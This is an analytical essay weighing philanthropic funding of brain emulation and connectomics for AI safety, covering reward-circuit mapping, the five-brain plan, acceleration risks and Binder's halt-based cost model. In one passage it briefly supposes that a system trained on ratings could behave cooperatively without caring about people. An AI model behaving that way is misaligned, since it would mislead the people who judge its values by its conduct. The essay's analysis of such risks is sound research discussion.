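An AGI trained from scratch could end up with goals nobody intended. An emulation of a kind, sensible person should have that person's goals and abilities, so its makers would have a better idea of what to expect. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, lists several uses for such an emulation. Many copies could work on alignment at high speed. Governments could allow emulations and ban every other kind of AGI. Engineers could also keep the emulation's innate drives and enlarge its cortex, hoping to make something cleverer that still cared about people. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, adds in *Whole brain emulation* that emulations might be easier to interpret than other human-level AI, because people have so much experience with human minds.

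For any of this to work, the emulation has to be accurate enough to keep the person's values, and those values have to be good. They also have to stay good when the emulation is copied, sped up or altered. And the emulation has to exist before other AGI makes it irrelevant.

Accuracy matters most in some of the brain's least understood regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, which help control hunger, fear and other drives. A team could get the cortex right but make mistakes in these regions. Byrnes warns that the emulation might then be as clever as the original person but lack whatever made that person safe.

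Even an accurate copy of a brain might not deserve much trust. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that people wage war and favour their own group, and that a straightforward copy would reproduce these faults. Scanning an admirable person wouldn't guarantee a trustworthy emulation, since even identical twins can turn out very differently. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI systems, whose makers can test them and inspect their internal states. 80,000 Hours worries that digital people who never age could keep a totalitarian government in power, and isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good overall.

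Another problem is that brain-like AGI may arrive before emulation. Byrnes long thought it unrealistic for emulation to come first, because anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AGI without copying a particular person. He now thinks that if a complete human connectome were already available, emulation might come first by a year or two with enough effort and luck. But that connectome would cost at least tens of billions of dollars, so a gift of $100 million would barely change the odds of emulation coming first.

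AI risk first drew Schons to brain emulation, but he is now less sure of that motive. The memo is sceptical of emulation throughout, but it says that if we do learn something useful about reward circuits from neuroscience, we will learn it long before anyone finishes an emulation, which favours maps.

### The argument that needs only maps

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries different actions, and a rule called the reward function scores the results. The system then becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Somebody has to choose the reward function, and a bad choice can produce a capable system with bad aims.

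Byrnes thinks brains work in a similar way. He estimates that about 96 percent of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during an animal's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes largely specify. These circuits send the rewards that train everything else, which is why pain feels bad and eating when hungry feels good. He wants researchers to find the drives behind human social and moral feelings, edit them, and build them into AGI.

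His case for connectomics has five premises:

1. Developers of AGI will have to choose a reward function.
2. Human kindness and morality grow out of innate drives.
3. Brain maps would make the circuits behind those drives much easier to find.
4. The same maps would reveal little about how the cortex learns.
5. Developers could use what researchers found.

How AGI arrives will determine whether developers face this choice in the form Byrnes describes. Today's language models learn mostly by imitating text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts their behaviour. In 2023 Byrnes expected such models to level off before they became AGI, and developers to turn to brain-like learning instead. If language models did lead to AGI, he expected it to happen so soon that no other research programme would matter. Language models have kept improving rapidly since then, which weakens his case for maps.

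Byrnes has good reasons to expect maps to help more with understanding drives than learning. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned and shows little about how it learned, just as a trained network's weights show little about the training procedure. The cortex is also fairly uniform, and researchers already have a map of a cubic millimetre of it from MICrONS. The hypothalamus and brainstem are more like a collection of special-purpose devices. Byrnes estimates that they contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and guesses that laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take three centuries. He expects maps to help laboratories choose which groups to study first, but not to replace the studies themselves.

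### Five brains for $150 million

Marblestone and Payne (2025), in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, turn this idea into a budget. They ask Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years to set up an FRO, the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative. It would map five brains from animals with contrasting social habits:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse
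- a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs
- a tree shrew, which is territorial and more closely related to primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies

About $50 million would go on microscopes, robots and storage, and $100 million on staff, supplies, computing and upkeep of the data.

| Year | Planned results |
|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes, a tested way of preparing tissue, and images of 10 cubic millimetres |
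| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, labelled by neurotransmitter and cell type |
| 3 | Labelled reward circuits and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Three more species, and a public event at which alignment researchers look for useful circuits |
| 5 | Finished datasets, a facility open to outside users, and a workshop with government agencies |

The plan gives no date for the female mouse. The plan's price of about $30 million per brain matches the total budget divided by five, so it already includes each brain's share of the equipment cost.

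That price looks much too low. At Schons's prices, a first mouse connectome and four more would cost $320–660 million in total. That estimate treats all five brains as mouse-sized, but a tree shrew's brain is roughly six times as large as a mouse's, so the set would contain about as much tissue as ten mouse brains. Even at PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a single mouse brain would cost 0.5 to 2.5 times the whole budget. Marblestone and Payne are relying on barcodes and better software to remove nearly all of the proofreading.

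The schedule is just as ambitious. The images due in the first year would cover 1,000 times the volume of E11 Bio's published pilot, and the mouse brain due a year later would be 50 times larger than that. Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched it, so they know the technology well but also have a stake in its success.

They also co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 15-author roadmap that cites an even lower price. If barcodes eliminated proofreading, a mouse connectome might cost $7 million after an initial $10 million for equipment. This estimate assumes about 50 rounds of imaging to read the barcodes. Microscopes with five lasers and cameras, and a more compact arrangement of the barcodes inside each cell, might reduce this to three rounds and cut imaging costs another twentyfold. The roadmap suggests that a human connectome could then cost less than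 $1 billion and be possible within ten years, compared with $20–59 trillion when it scales up Wellcome's figures for electron microscopy. But at 2025 speeds, segmentation alone would cost more than the roadmap's total price for either a mouse or a human brain, so computing would have to become far cheaper too.

The roadmap's recommendations are more cautious than its lowest cost estimates suggest. Like Zanichelli and colleagues, it recommends starting with the smallest suitable animal. It also prioritizes optical mapping of whole brains, from mice up to monkeys and humans, and finding the simplest animals whose deep-brain structures correspond to those of mammals. It further recommends comparing ancient drives across species and testing ideas about rewards with experiments on living brains.

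In July 2026, *Science*, a White House report on research policy (Kratsios, 2026), recommended "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping connections in mammalian brains. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for “moonshot infrastructure” for connectomics*, the White House expects the maps to help with depression, addiction and autism. The neurobiologist Jason Shepherd told the magazine he feared that large programmes would displace basic research. That fear matters for the safety case too, because understanding reward circuits would take a lot of basic research after the maps were finished.

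### Whether wiring reveals what an animal wants

Suppose a map shows that a neuron connects to cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. Researchers would know where one part of the reward signal comes from, but not whether the neuron fires when the animal eats, gets warm or meets a companion.

The best-understood example comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire in a burst when the song comes out better than expected and go quiet when it comes out worse. Researchers have traced this signal back to brain areas that learn the tutor's song. The wiring helped them find the pathway, but they discovered what the bird was rewarded for by recording its neurons while it sang.

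Recordings might also allow researchers to calculate rewards. In a standard model of learning, dopamine signals the gap between what an animal expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward, V is the value the animal places on its current situation, V′ is the value it places on the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. Given δ, V, V′ and γ, we could solve for r, but a map of a dead brain supplies none of these numbers. The calculation is hard even in living animals because, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, rewards have many components that change with hunger, age and social setting. Inferring rewards from behaviour alone is also hard, since several reward functions can explain the same choices.

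Maps have helped more directly in flies, where researchers have traced connections that carry signals for different kinds of reward. But the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, which can act on cells without a synapse and so don't show up in a plain wiring diagram. Byrnes would therefore like maps that also show neuropeptides and their receptors, which favours expansion microscopy.

The five-brain plan also makes it hard to tell differences between species from differences between individuals. Marblestone and Payne want to learn which circuits the species share and which ones differ. A circuit that appears in all five brains would probably be important. But with only one vole, a researcher couldn't tell whether an unusual circuit was typical of voles or unique to that animal. This is a serious problem because wiring differs a good deal even between worms of the same age and sex.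 Differences between the male and female mouse might also have nothing to do with sex.

Byrnes himself doubts that animal drives match human ones closely enough, and worries that even chimpanzees may differ in important ways. Some lessons from animals would probably carry over to humans, such as how a brain recognises a companion and turns that recognition into a reward, but animals might not share the mix of drives that makes people decent.

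A donor could test the basic idea on flies for much less than $150 million. Researchers already have complete fly connectomes, so a team could predict from the wiring which experiences a fly should find rewarding, then test those predictions experimentally. Five people working for two years would cost about $1.5 million at Schons's salary figure. If the team did no better than one without the map, there would be little reason to expect quick results from mammals.

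### Whether AI developers could use the answer

Biological rewards depend on a body. A circuit that responds to the smell of a pup or the warmth of a companion has no obvious counterpart in a language model, so developers would need to extract a general principle from it. Developers can already try some useful principles without any further mapping. For example, water stops being rewarding once an animal has drunk enough. An AI system with rewards like this would gain less and less from making more paperclips, so it would have less reason to turn the whole world into them. A map would have to add something that isn't in psychology textbooks, most likely the details of social instincts.

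According to the memo, developers probably don't need more information about human values, since language models have already absorbed a great deal of it from human writing. Marblestone and Payne make the good counterargument that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. They compare current training methods to judging a sociopath by outward behaviour. Someone can behave cooperatively without empathy, and a system that learns to earn good ratings might do the same. Their comparison shows why a better reward function would be valuable, but not that copying one from an animal would work. A reward that produces affection in a vole could have quite different effects on a system with other abilities and surroundings.

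Developers would also need a reason to adopt the results. Byrnes separates research on rewards, which concerns the goals a system should have, from research on how it learns to achieve them. AI companies can increase capabilities by working almost entirely on learning. That makes research on rewards unlikely to speed up AGI and explains why so few people do it. It also means a company in a hurry could ignore the findings unless they improved its products or a regulator required their use.

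### The argument that the research would do harm

Some people who fear AGI think donors should avoid emulation research. They accept that a complete human emulation could help humanity, but they don't believe anyone could build one in a single step. Because some parts of the brain are easier to measure and copy than others, a project that made progress would produce partial emulations first, such as an accurate model of how one kind of neuron learns or a working emulation of a mouse cortex.

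AI companies could combine these pieces with ordinary machine learning. They might enlarge an emulated mouse cortex many times over and train it on human tasks, long before anyone had emulated a person. On this view, research that solves between 5 and 95 percent of the problem does harm, and most projects would stop in that range.

Teams would also be tempted to fill gaps in their data by training the model until it performed well, which could make it more capable without making it more human. Secrecy wouldn't be a realistic solution, because the work would take many years and a large staff. There is already commercial interest in this area. One company, Flourish, has raised $500 million and hopes to find the brain's core learning algorithm.

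Byrnes agrees that emulation research in general is probably harmful, but he makes an exception for connectomics. He doubts that a whole-brain map would show anything about a small patch of cortex that laboratories hadn't already measured on ordinary grants. A map also records the brain at a single moment, so it doesn't show how an animal learned something new. His critics find this partly persuasive, but they think publishing a mouse connectome would still make partial emulations easier to build.

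Byrnes has the better argument about maps, but his defence doesn't cover everything an emulation needs. An emulation also needs the update rules, and measuring them means studying how neurons learn, which is close to what the critics fear most. A donor who accepts his reasoning should be much more willing to pay for maps of the hypothalamus than for a $100 million programme of experiments on how synapses change.

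Part of the disagreement is about how much time is left before AGI. One critic thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away and hopes that treaties and social pressure could delay it further, so losing even a little time would be harmful. Byrnes puts the chance that AGI is that far away below half. He expects attempts to delay it to fail eventually, and would accept AGI arriving very slightly sooner in return for a better chance of solving alignment.

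### How much sooner AGI might arrive

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the harm directly. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the gift's share of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience. The central figures are 3 percent and 7 percent:

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days

A gift of $100 million would bring AGI forward by about a day, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. This estimate doesn't depend on how long AGI takes to arrive, because a longer wait makes the gift a smaller part of total spending but also leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to.

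The 3 percent comes partly from a list of 20 major advances in AI. Only two of them clearly drew on neuroscience: the original neural network idea, from 1958, and the convolutional networks of 1989, whose design was based on the visual system. Thirteen drew nothing from it, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memo also considers a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AGI by five years. That would raise neuroscience's share to 10 percent, but the estimated speedup would still be only a few days.

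This is reassuring about neuroscience as a whole, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. They agree that AI has borrowed little from the brain so far, which they attribute to how little neuroscientists understand. They worry about a project that succeeds where earlier ones failed. If a $100 million programme had a 1 percent chance of revealing something that brought AGI forward by five years, the expected acceleration would be 18 days, or six months if the chance were 10 percent. The memo's estimate of a day or so seems about right for a wiring map, but it could be far too low for a programme aimed at how the cortex learns.

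### A smaller map for the same purpose

If the drives are what matter, a donor could start with part of a brain. Byrnes estimates that innate circuits take up about 4 percent of the brain, which would be 20 cubic millimetres in a mouse. Mapping this volume with electron microscopes and PATHFINDER would cost roughly $16–28 million, based on the earlier estimate of $8–14 million for half the volume. The hypothalamus and brainstem probably take up a larger share of a mouse's brain, because its cortex is relatively small. If that share is 20 percent, the map would cost $80–140 million. Labelling neuropeptides would add to either price. The map would also cut off fibres from the cortex, which carry much of what the animal has learned about its companions.

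For the same money, a donor could map these regions in several mice instead of mapping one whole brain, and learn how much individuals differ. The smaller map would also contain little or no cortex, which should satisfy most of the critics. Studying human drives would still be expensive. A human hypothalamus is about four cubic centimetres, as much as eight mouse brains, so mapping it at the same price per cubic centimetre would cost $3–6 billion.

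## The case that money spent now would come too late

AGI will probably arrive before anyone can emulate a human brain. AI could then do most of the remaining research, so money spent today might save only a few days. The 2026 memo on whole brain emulation and the AI transition makes this argument in the most detail. By its estimate, a $100 million gift would have about three chances in a million of averting an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Cheaper scanning improves those odds only if it also saves time.

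The memo appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, on 28 April 2026 under the handle djbinder. Its author is almost certainly Damon Binder, because his AI Frontiers profile page, *Damon Binder*, lists the same employer, Oxford institute and physics doctorate as djbinder's own profile. Binder is a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He says the ideas are his own and that he heavily edited the main text while working with the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices.

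### Why a human emulation would probably follow AGI

Binder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten (2031 to 2036). Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, but he thinks it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that a human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology kept improving at the same rate and enough people invested in it. An emulation could come first only if it arrived early and AGI was late.

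The gap is wider than these dates suggest, because Schons's forecast is for an emulation of a generic brain, and Binder thinks its synapses would not change. Most of the proposed safety uses need a copy of a particular trusted person, and the copy must be able to learn and remember over weeks or months. That kind of emulation would take longer to develop.

Binder accepts that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as the AI industry does, would speed up brain emulation, but he doubts anyone will spend that much before AGI. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times the field's current annual spending, but the field couldn't put it to use quickly, and Binder expects it to achieve almost nothing if AGI is less than five years away.

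### What would remain to be done after AGI

Suppose AGI arrived tomorrow and soon led to AI far better than people at research. Binder expects tracing and proofreading to become almost free, and experiments to become much better designed. The physical work would still take time.

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature, and the work needs at least two batches |
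| Testing an emulation on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue preparation and the number of microscopes |

These ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months. Binder puts the total at six months if nearly everything works the first time and the project spends about $10 billion on equipment. He thinks it could easily take more than a year, and a cautious team might add a monkey between the mouse and the human. He uses 12 months in his model.

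He doubts that even a superintelligent AI could avoid the scan. A person's memories depend on details about 15 nanometres wide, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and no known method could read that much information from a living brain without damaging it.

He may be too confident that computing won't be a constraint. At 2025 speeds, segmenting a human brain in a year would take 2.4 to 4.8 million graphics chips. That is 6 to 12 percent of the roughly 40 million he expects the world to have by the end of 2026. His appendix estimates no more than 300 chips for a year, at least 8,000 times fewer. AI might improve the software that much, but nobody has done it yet.

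If the rest of this argument is right, most early research would lose its value. If an AI could design a better staining method in a week, a method that took people five years to develop would be of little use. Even a finished mouse connectome would help only if it recorded the right molecules, and nobody will know which ones those are until somebody works out the update rules.

### Why Binder's case depends on a halt to AI

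An emulation that arrived after AGI would have to compete with it. Running an emulated expert would cost $40,000 an hour. It would work at up to five times human speed, so each hour's worth of human work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, while a living expert charges about $200. One percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations, and the chips needed for each one could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

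Binder therefore sees no role for emulations while AI development continues freely. His best case for them is a world in which AGI exists, governments recognise the danger of going further, and a global halt lasts long enough for somebody to build and use emulations.

These circumstances are narrow, because the halt would have to stop AI from improving while letting existing AI run the emulation project. People who trusted that AI to reproduce a human mind correctly might also trust it with the alignment research they wanted the emulation for, and people who didn't trust it would have reason to doubt the emulation too. Emulations would be most useful if people could check the AI's work on brains more easily than its work on alignment, which might be possible because they could compare an emulated mouse with a real one.

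### What it is worth to finish sooner

Suppose the halt collapses at a constant rate of h per month. The chance that it is still in force after t months is e^(−ht). An emulation takes T months without the gift and T − D months with it. The gift makes a difference only if the halt collapses between those two dates, and the chance of that is

e^(−h(T−D)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hDe^(−hT)

The approximation works when D is much shorter than the halt's expected length, 1/h. The gift is worth little if the halt is very stable, because the emulation would be ready in time anyway. It is also worth little if the halt is very fragile, because the halt would collapse before the emulation was ready, even with the gift.

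To find the best case, we set the derivative with respect to h to zero:

De^(−hT)(1 − hT) = 0

This gives h = 1/T, so the gift is worth most when the halt's expected length equals the time it takes to build an emulation. Substituting this into the approximation gives a maximum of

D ÷ (eT)

With D = 0.3 months, or about nine days, and T = 12 months, the maximum is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percent. Binder cuts this to 0.3 percent because the halt is unlikely to last exactly the ideal time. In his formula, a halt with an expected length of about three and a half months or about seven years gives 0.3 percent, so the cut seems reasonable.

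The nine days come from a table that Binder made for a $100 million gift.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before then | Gift's share of the total | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
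| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

If AGI arrives later, the field has more time to produce something useful, but the gift is a smaller part of the total. The two effects roughly cancel out over the first ten years. Binder's numbers for the time saved by the whole field are his guesses about how much of today's work would survive.

### From nine days to a reduction in risk

Binder then estimates how likely this world is. He puts the chance that emulations would be useful in principle at 10 percent, and the chance that international politics would allow a halt in that case at another 10 percent, which makes 1 percent overall. He assumes that having emulations before the halt collapsed would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, and calls this generous. The result for $100 million is

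0.003 × 0.01 × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the gift reduces risk by 0.03 basis points, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

| Gift | Time saved | Risk reduction | Reduction per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 0.015 basis points | 1.5 basis points |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.03 basis points | 0.3 basis points |
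| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.05 basis points | 0.05 basis points |

Binder thinks the smallest gift might be cost-effective, the middle one probably isn't, and the largest falls well short. He doesn't give a threshold for cost-effectiveness, but these judgements imply one between 0.3 and 1.5 basis points per billion.

The figures are averages, and additional dollars in a larger gift achieve less. Increasing a gift from $10 million to $100 million would save another 0.15 months for the extra $90 million, or about 0.17 basis points per billion dollars.

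The result for $10 million is also uncertain, because Binder doesn't explain why he chose 0.15 months as the time it would save if AGI is five years away. In that case, $10 million would be about 4 percent of the field's spending. By the method he used for $100 million, it would save 0.04 months, and the result would be 0.4 basis points per billion. The higher figure could still be right if a small gift went to the best projects.

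### Whether cheap scanning changes the answer

The model doesn't include the price of a scan. Binder assumes that the time needed to learn the update rules determines when emulation arrives, and that other people scan mice and build microscopes in the meantime. If so, cutting the price of a mouse connectome from $300 million to $10 million wouldn't make a human emulation arrive sooner.

But that assumption conflicts with his own timetable, in which the mouse test has to wait for a first version of the update rules and the human scan has to wait for the mouse test. The test and the scan take up 40 to 57 percent of the total time, so better scanning could save some of that time.

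Buying microscopes early would save very little time. Scanning a human brain in three months would require about 64,000 fast light microscopes of a kind nobody has built yet. At Binder's figure of $50,000 to $100,000 in components for each one, $100 million would buy 1,000 to 2,000 of them and shorten the scan by one to three days. Manufacturing capacity would matter more, because the world makes only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. AGI might solve that problem too. In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Binder argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

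Working out the method in advance could save more time. If somebody had already expanded, stained and imaged a whole mouse brain without losing any of it, a later team might avoid one or two rounds of trial and error. Binder optimistically estimates that each round takes two months, so this could save two to four months. A $100 million gift would be responsible for that whole saving only if nobody else would have done the work and AI didn't immediately find a better method.

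Cheap scanning could also let a project scan a human brain with every label that might matter while others were still working out the update rules. This would save the two to four months that the scan takes if the labels turned out to be right, but otherwise the team would need another donor and another scan. A government worried enough to halt AI would probably pay billions of dollars for a chance to save that time, so the price of scanning would rarely stop it.

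Scanning would matter most if an emulation with fixed synapses were good enough. People can do some thinking without lasting changes to their synapses, such as holding a few facts in mind while solving a problem. If such an emulation could do useful work for a few minutes before being reset, the project could skip most of the update rules. Alignment research takes much longer than that, though, so each copy would have to rely on notes from earlier copies, with no memory of writing them.

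### Rerunning the model

For a $100 million gift, each percentage point in the middle column below corresponds to one basis point per billion dollars if Binder's other inputs stay the same. One of those inputs is different in the last row.

| Case | Chance that the halt collapses between the two dates | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's central case | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| Halt expected to last 1 year | 0.9% | 0.9 |
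| Halt expected to last 5 years | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| Halt expected to last 20 years | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Gift saves 3 months, with Binder's cut | 3% | 3 |
| Gift saves 3 months, halt expected to last 5 years | 4% | 4 |
| Gift saves 3 months, halt expected to last 1 year | 9% | 9 |
| AGI 20 years away, so the gift saves 0.1 months | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 15% chance of a useful halt instead of 1% | 0.3% | 4.5 |

If the gift saved three months instead of nine days, it would be ten times as valuable and would exceed the threshold that Binder's judgements imply. This is the best argument for spending on scanning methods, but it holds only if the gift saves three times as much time as he expects from the whole field over five years.

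A longer halt makes the emulation more likely to be ready in time, but it can also make the gift less valuable. If the expected halt is one year, an emulation that takes 12 months has a 37 percent chance of being ready in time without the gift. If the expected halt is five years, the chance is 82 percent, so the gift can add less.

The best case depends only on the ratio of D to T, so a longer T matters less if D rises with it. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. If he is right, an emulation might take three years after AGI instead of one. A gift that still saved only nine days would then be worth a third as much in the best case. But more of today's laboratory work would also keep its value, so D would probably rise above nine days.

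The most important input is the 1 percent chance that emulations are useful and a halt happens, which is the product of two 10 percent chances. If both were 2 percent, the overall chance would be 0.04 percent, and if they were 50 and 30 percent, it would be 15 percent. The answer differs by a factor of almost 400 between those cases, and there is little evidence to choose between them. Changing the halt's expected length from 1 year to 20 changes the answer only about eightfold. A donor has little influence over the chance of a halt, but can choose projects that save more time.

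### How much the estimate can support

Binder calls the model very stylised, and nearly every input is a judgement. His inputs together would have to be too pessimistic by a factor of five for a $100 million gift to reach 1.5 basis points per billion, and guesses like these could easily be that far off. For a $1 billion gift, they would have to be too pessimistic by a factor of 30, so his case against very large gifts is stronger.

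The AI-written appendices contain mistakes, but these matter less here because the calculation is in the main text. One appendix gives the width of an expanded block of brain tissue as 16 centimetres, but a one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold would be 1.6 centimetres wide. The error makes the block's volume a thousand times too large. The arithmetic in the appendices would need checking before anyone used them for a budget.

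The argument has received little public scrutiny. By June 2026 the memo had 38 points and two comments on LessWrong, and neither comment discussed the model's numbers. In one, a reader agreed that emulation was a bad investment and unlikely to help with AGI risk, but mostly advised Binder to explain how AI had helped with the writing, because readers tend to dismiss AI-written posts that don't. In the other, Binder thanked the reader and said he had added a note.

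The model also assigns no value to uses of brain maps that don't require an emulation. A donor who funds maps to learn about reward circuits doesn't need a halt, a human scan or a complete set of update rules.

Even a small chance that brain maps lead to another important discovery could matter more than their use in emulation. Binder's figure for emulation, a 0.03 basis point cut in existential risk for $100 million, equals a 1 in 3,300 chance of a discovery that cuts the risk by one percentage point. A donor who thinks the maps' other uses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to such a discovery should value that chance more than three times as highly as the benefit from emulation.

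But maps can also come too late. The five-brain plan by Marblestone and Payne would deliver labelled reward circuits in its third year, which would be around 2030 at best if work began in 2027. Laboratories would then need time to find out what the circuits do. If AGI arrived in 2031, developers would have almost no time to use the results, though they might have several years if it arrived in 2036.

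### Evidence on when AGI might arrive

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, gives a short history that supports early dates. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in how people see AI's progress, but the events he lists are public:

- In March 2023, AI passed the bar exam.
- In July 2024, AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later it reached gold.
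- In 2025, AI helped to write new mathematical proofs.
- More recently, systems such as Claude Mythos have found previously unknown flaws in software.

Clark argued in May 2026 that AI progress was accelerating, and by late that year AI was settling well-known open problems in mathematics. These developments make it harder to expect that AGI will take until the late 2040s, which strengthens Binder's claim that AGI will come before a human emulation.

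There is less evidence about how quickly an emulation would follow. Computers can check a proof or a software flaw in minutes, but testing how synapses change requires neurons that take months to grow. No one has yet seen AI run a biological project on the scale of a whole-brain scan, so the 12 months in Binder's model is still a guess. Faster progress could also make a halt more likely, by alarming governments into agreeing to one, or less likely, by leaving them too little time to negotiate.

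Early AGI would also be a problem for a donor funding mouse maps. On an ordinary budget, a mouse connectome begun in early 2027 would take until 2033 or 2034. If AGI arrived in 2031, the project would still be imaging its first brain or correcting the map.

### If AGI takes much longer

Binder's last row, which assumes AGI is 20 years away, probably undervalues early work. By then a human emulation might be nearly finished, and a gift could help it arrive before AGI, so a halt would no longer be necessary.

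Suppose a donor sees a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives between 2045 and 2065, spread evenly over those years, and expects a human emulation during the same period. Each month that a gift sped up the emulation would then raise the chance of it arriving before AGI by about 0.08 percentage points. Binder's 10 percent chance that emulations are useful would still apply, as would the 10 percentage points of risk.

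The answer then depends on how much time $100 million would save. That sum is about 3 percent of the $3 billion that Binder expects the field to spend over 20 years. If it saved the same share of the time, it would save about seven months, which would give about 6 basis points per billion, 20 times his central estimate. But a human emulation is likely to cost much more than $3 billion. If it cost $30 billion, the gift would pay for a 300th of it and save about 24 days, which would give 0.7 basis points per billion.

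Both results are proportional to the assumed 20 percent chance of AGI arriving that late. A donor who put that chance at 5 percent would get 0.2 to 1.5 basis points per billion, close to Binder's own estimates. Expecting later AGI is therefore a strong reason for the gift only if the donor also expects other funders to pay most of the tens of billions that a human emulation would need.
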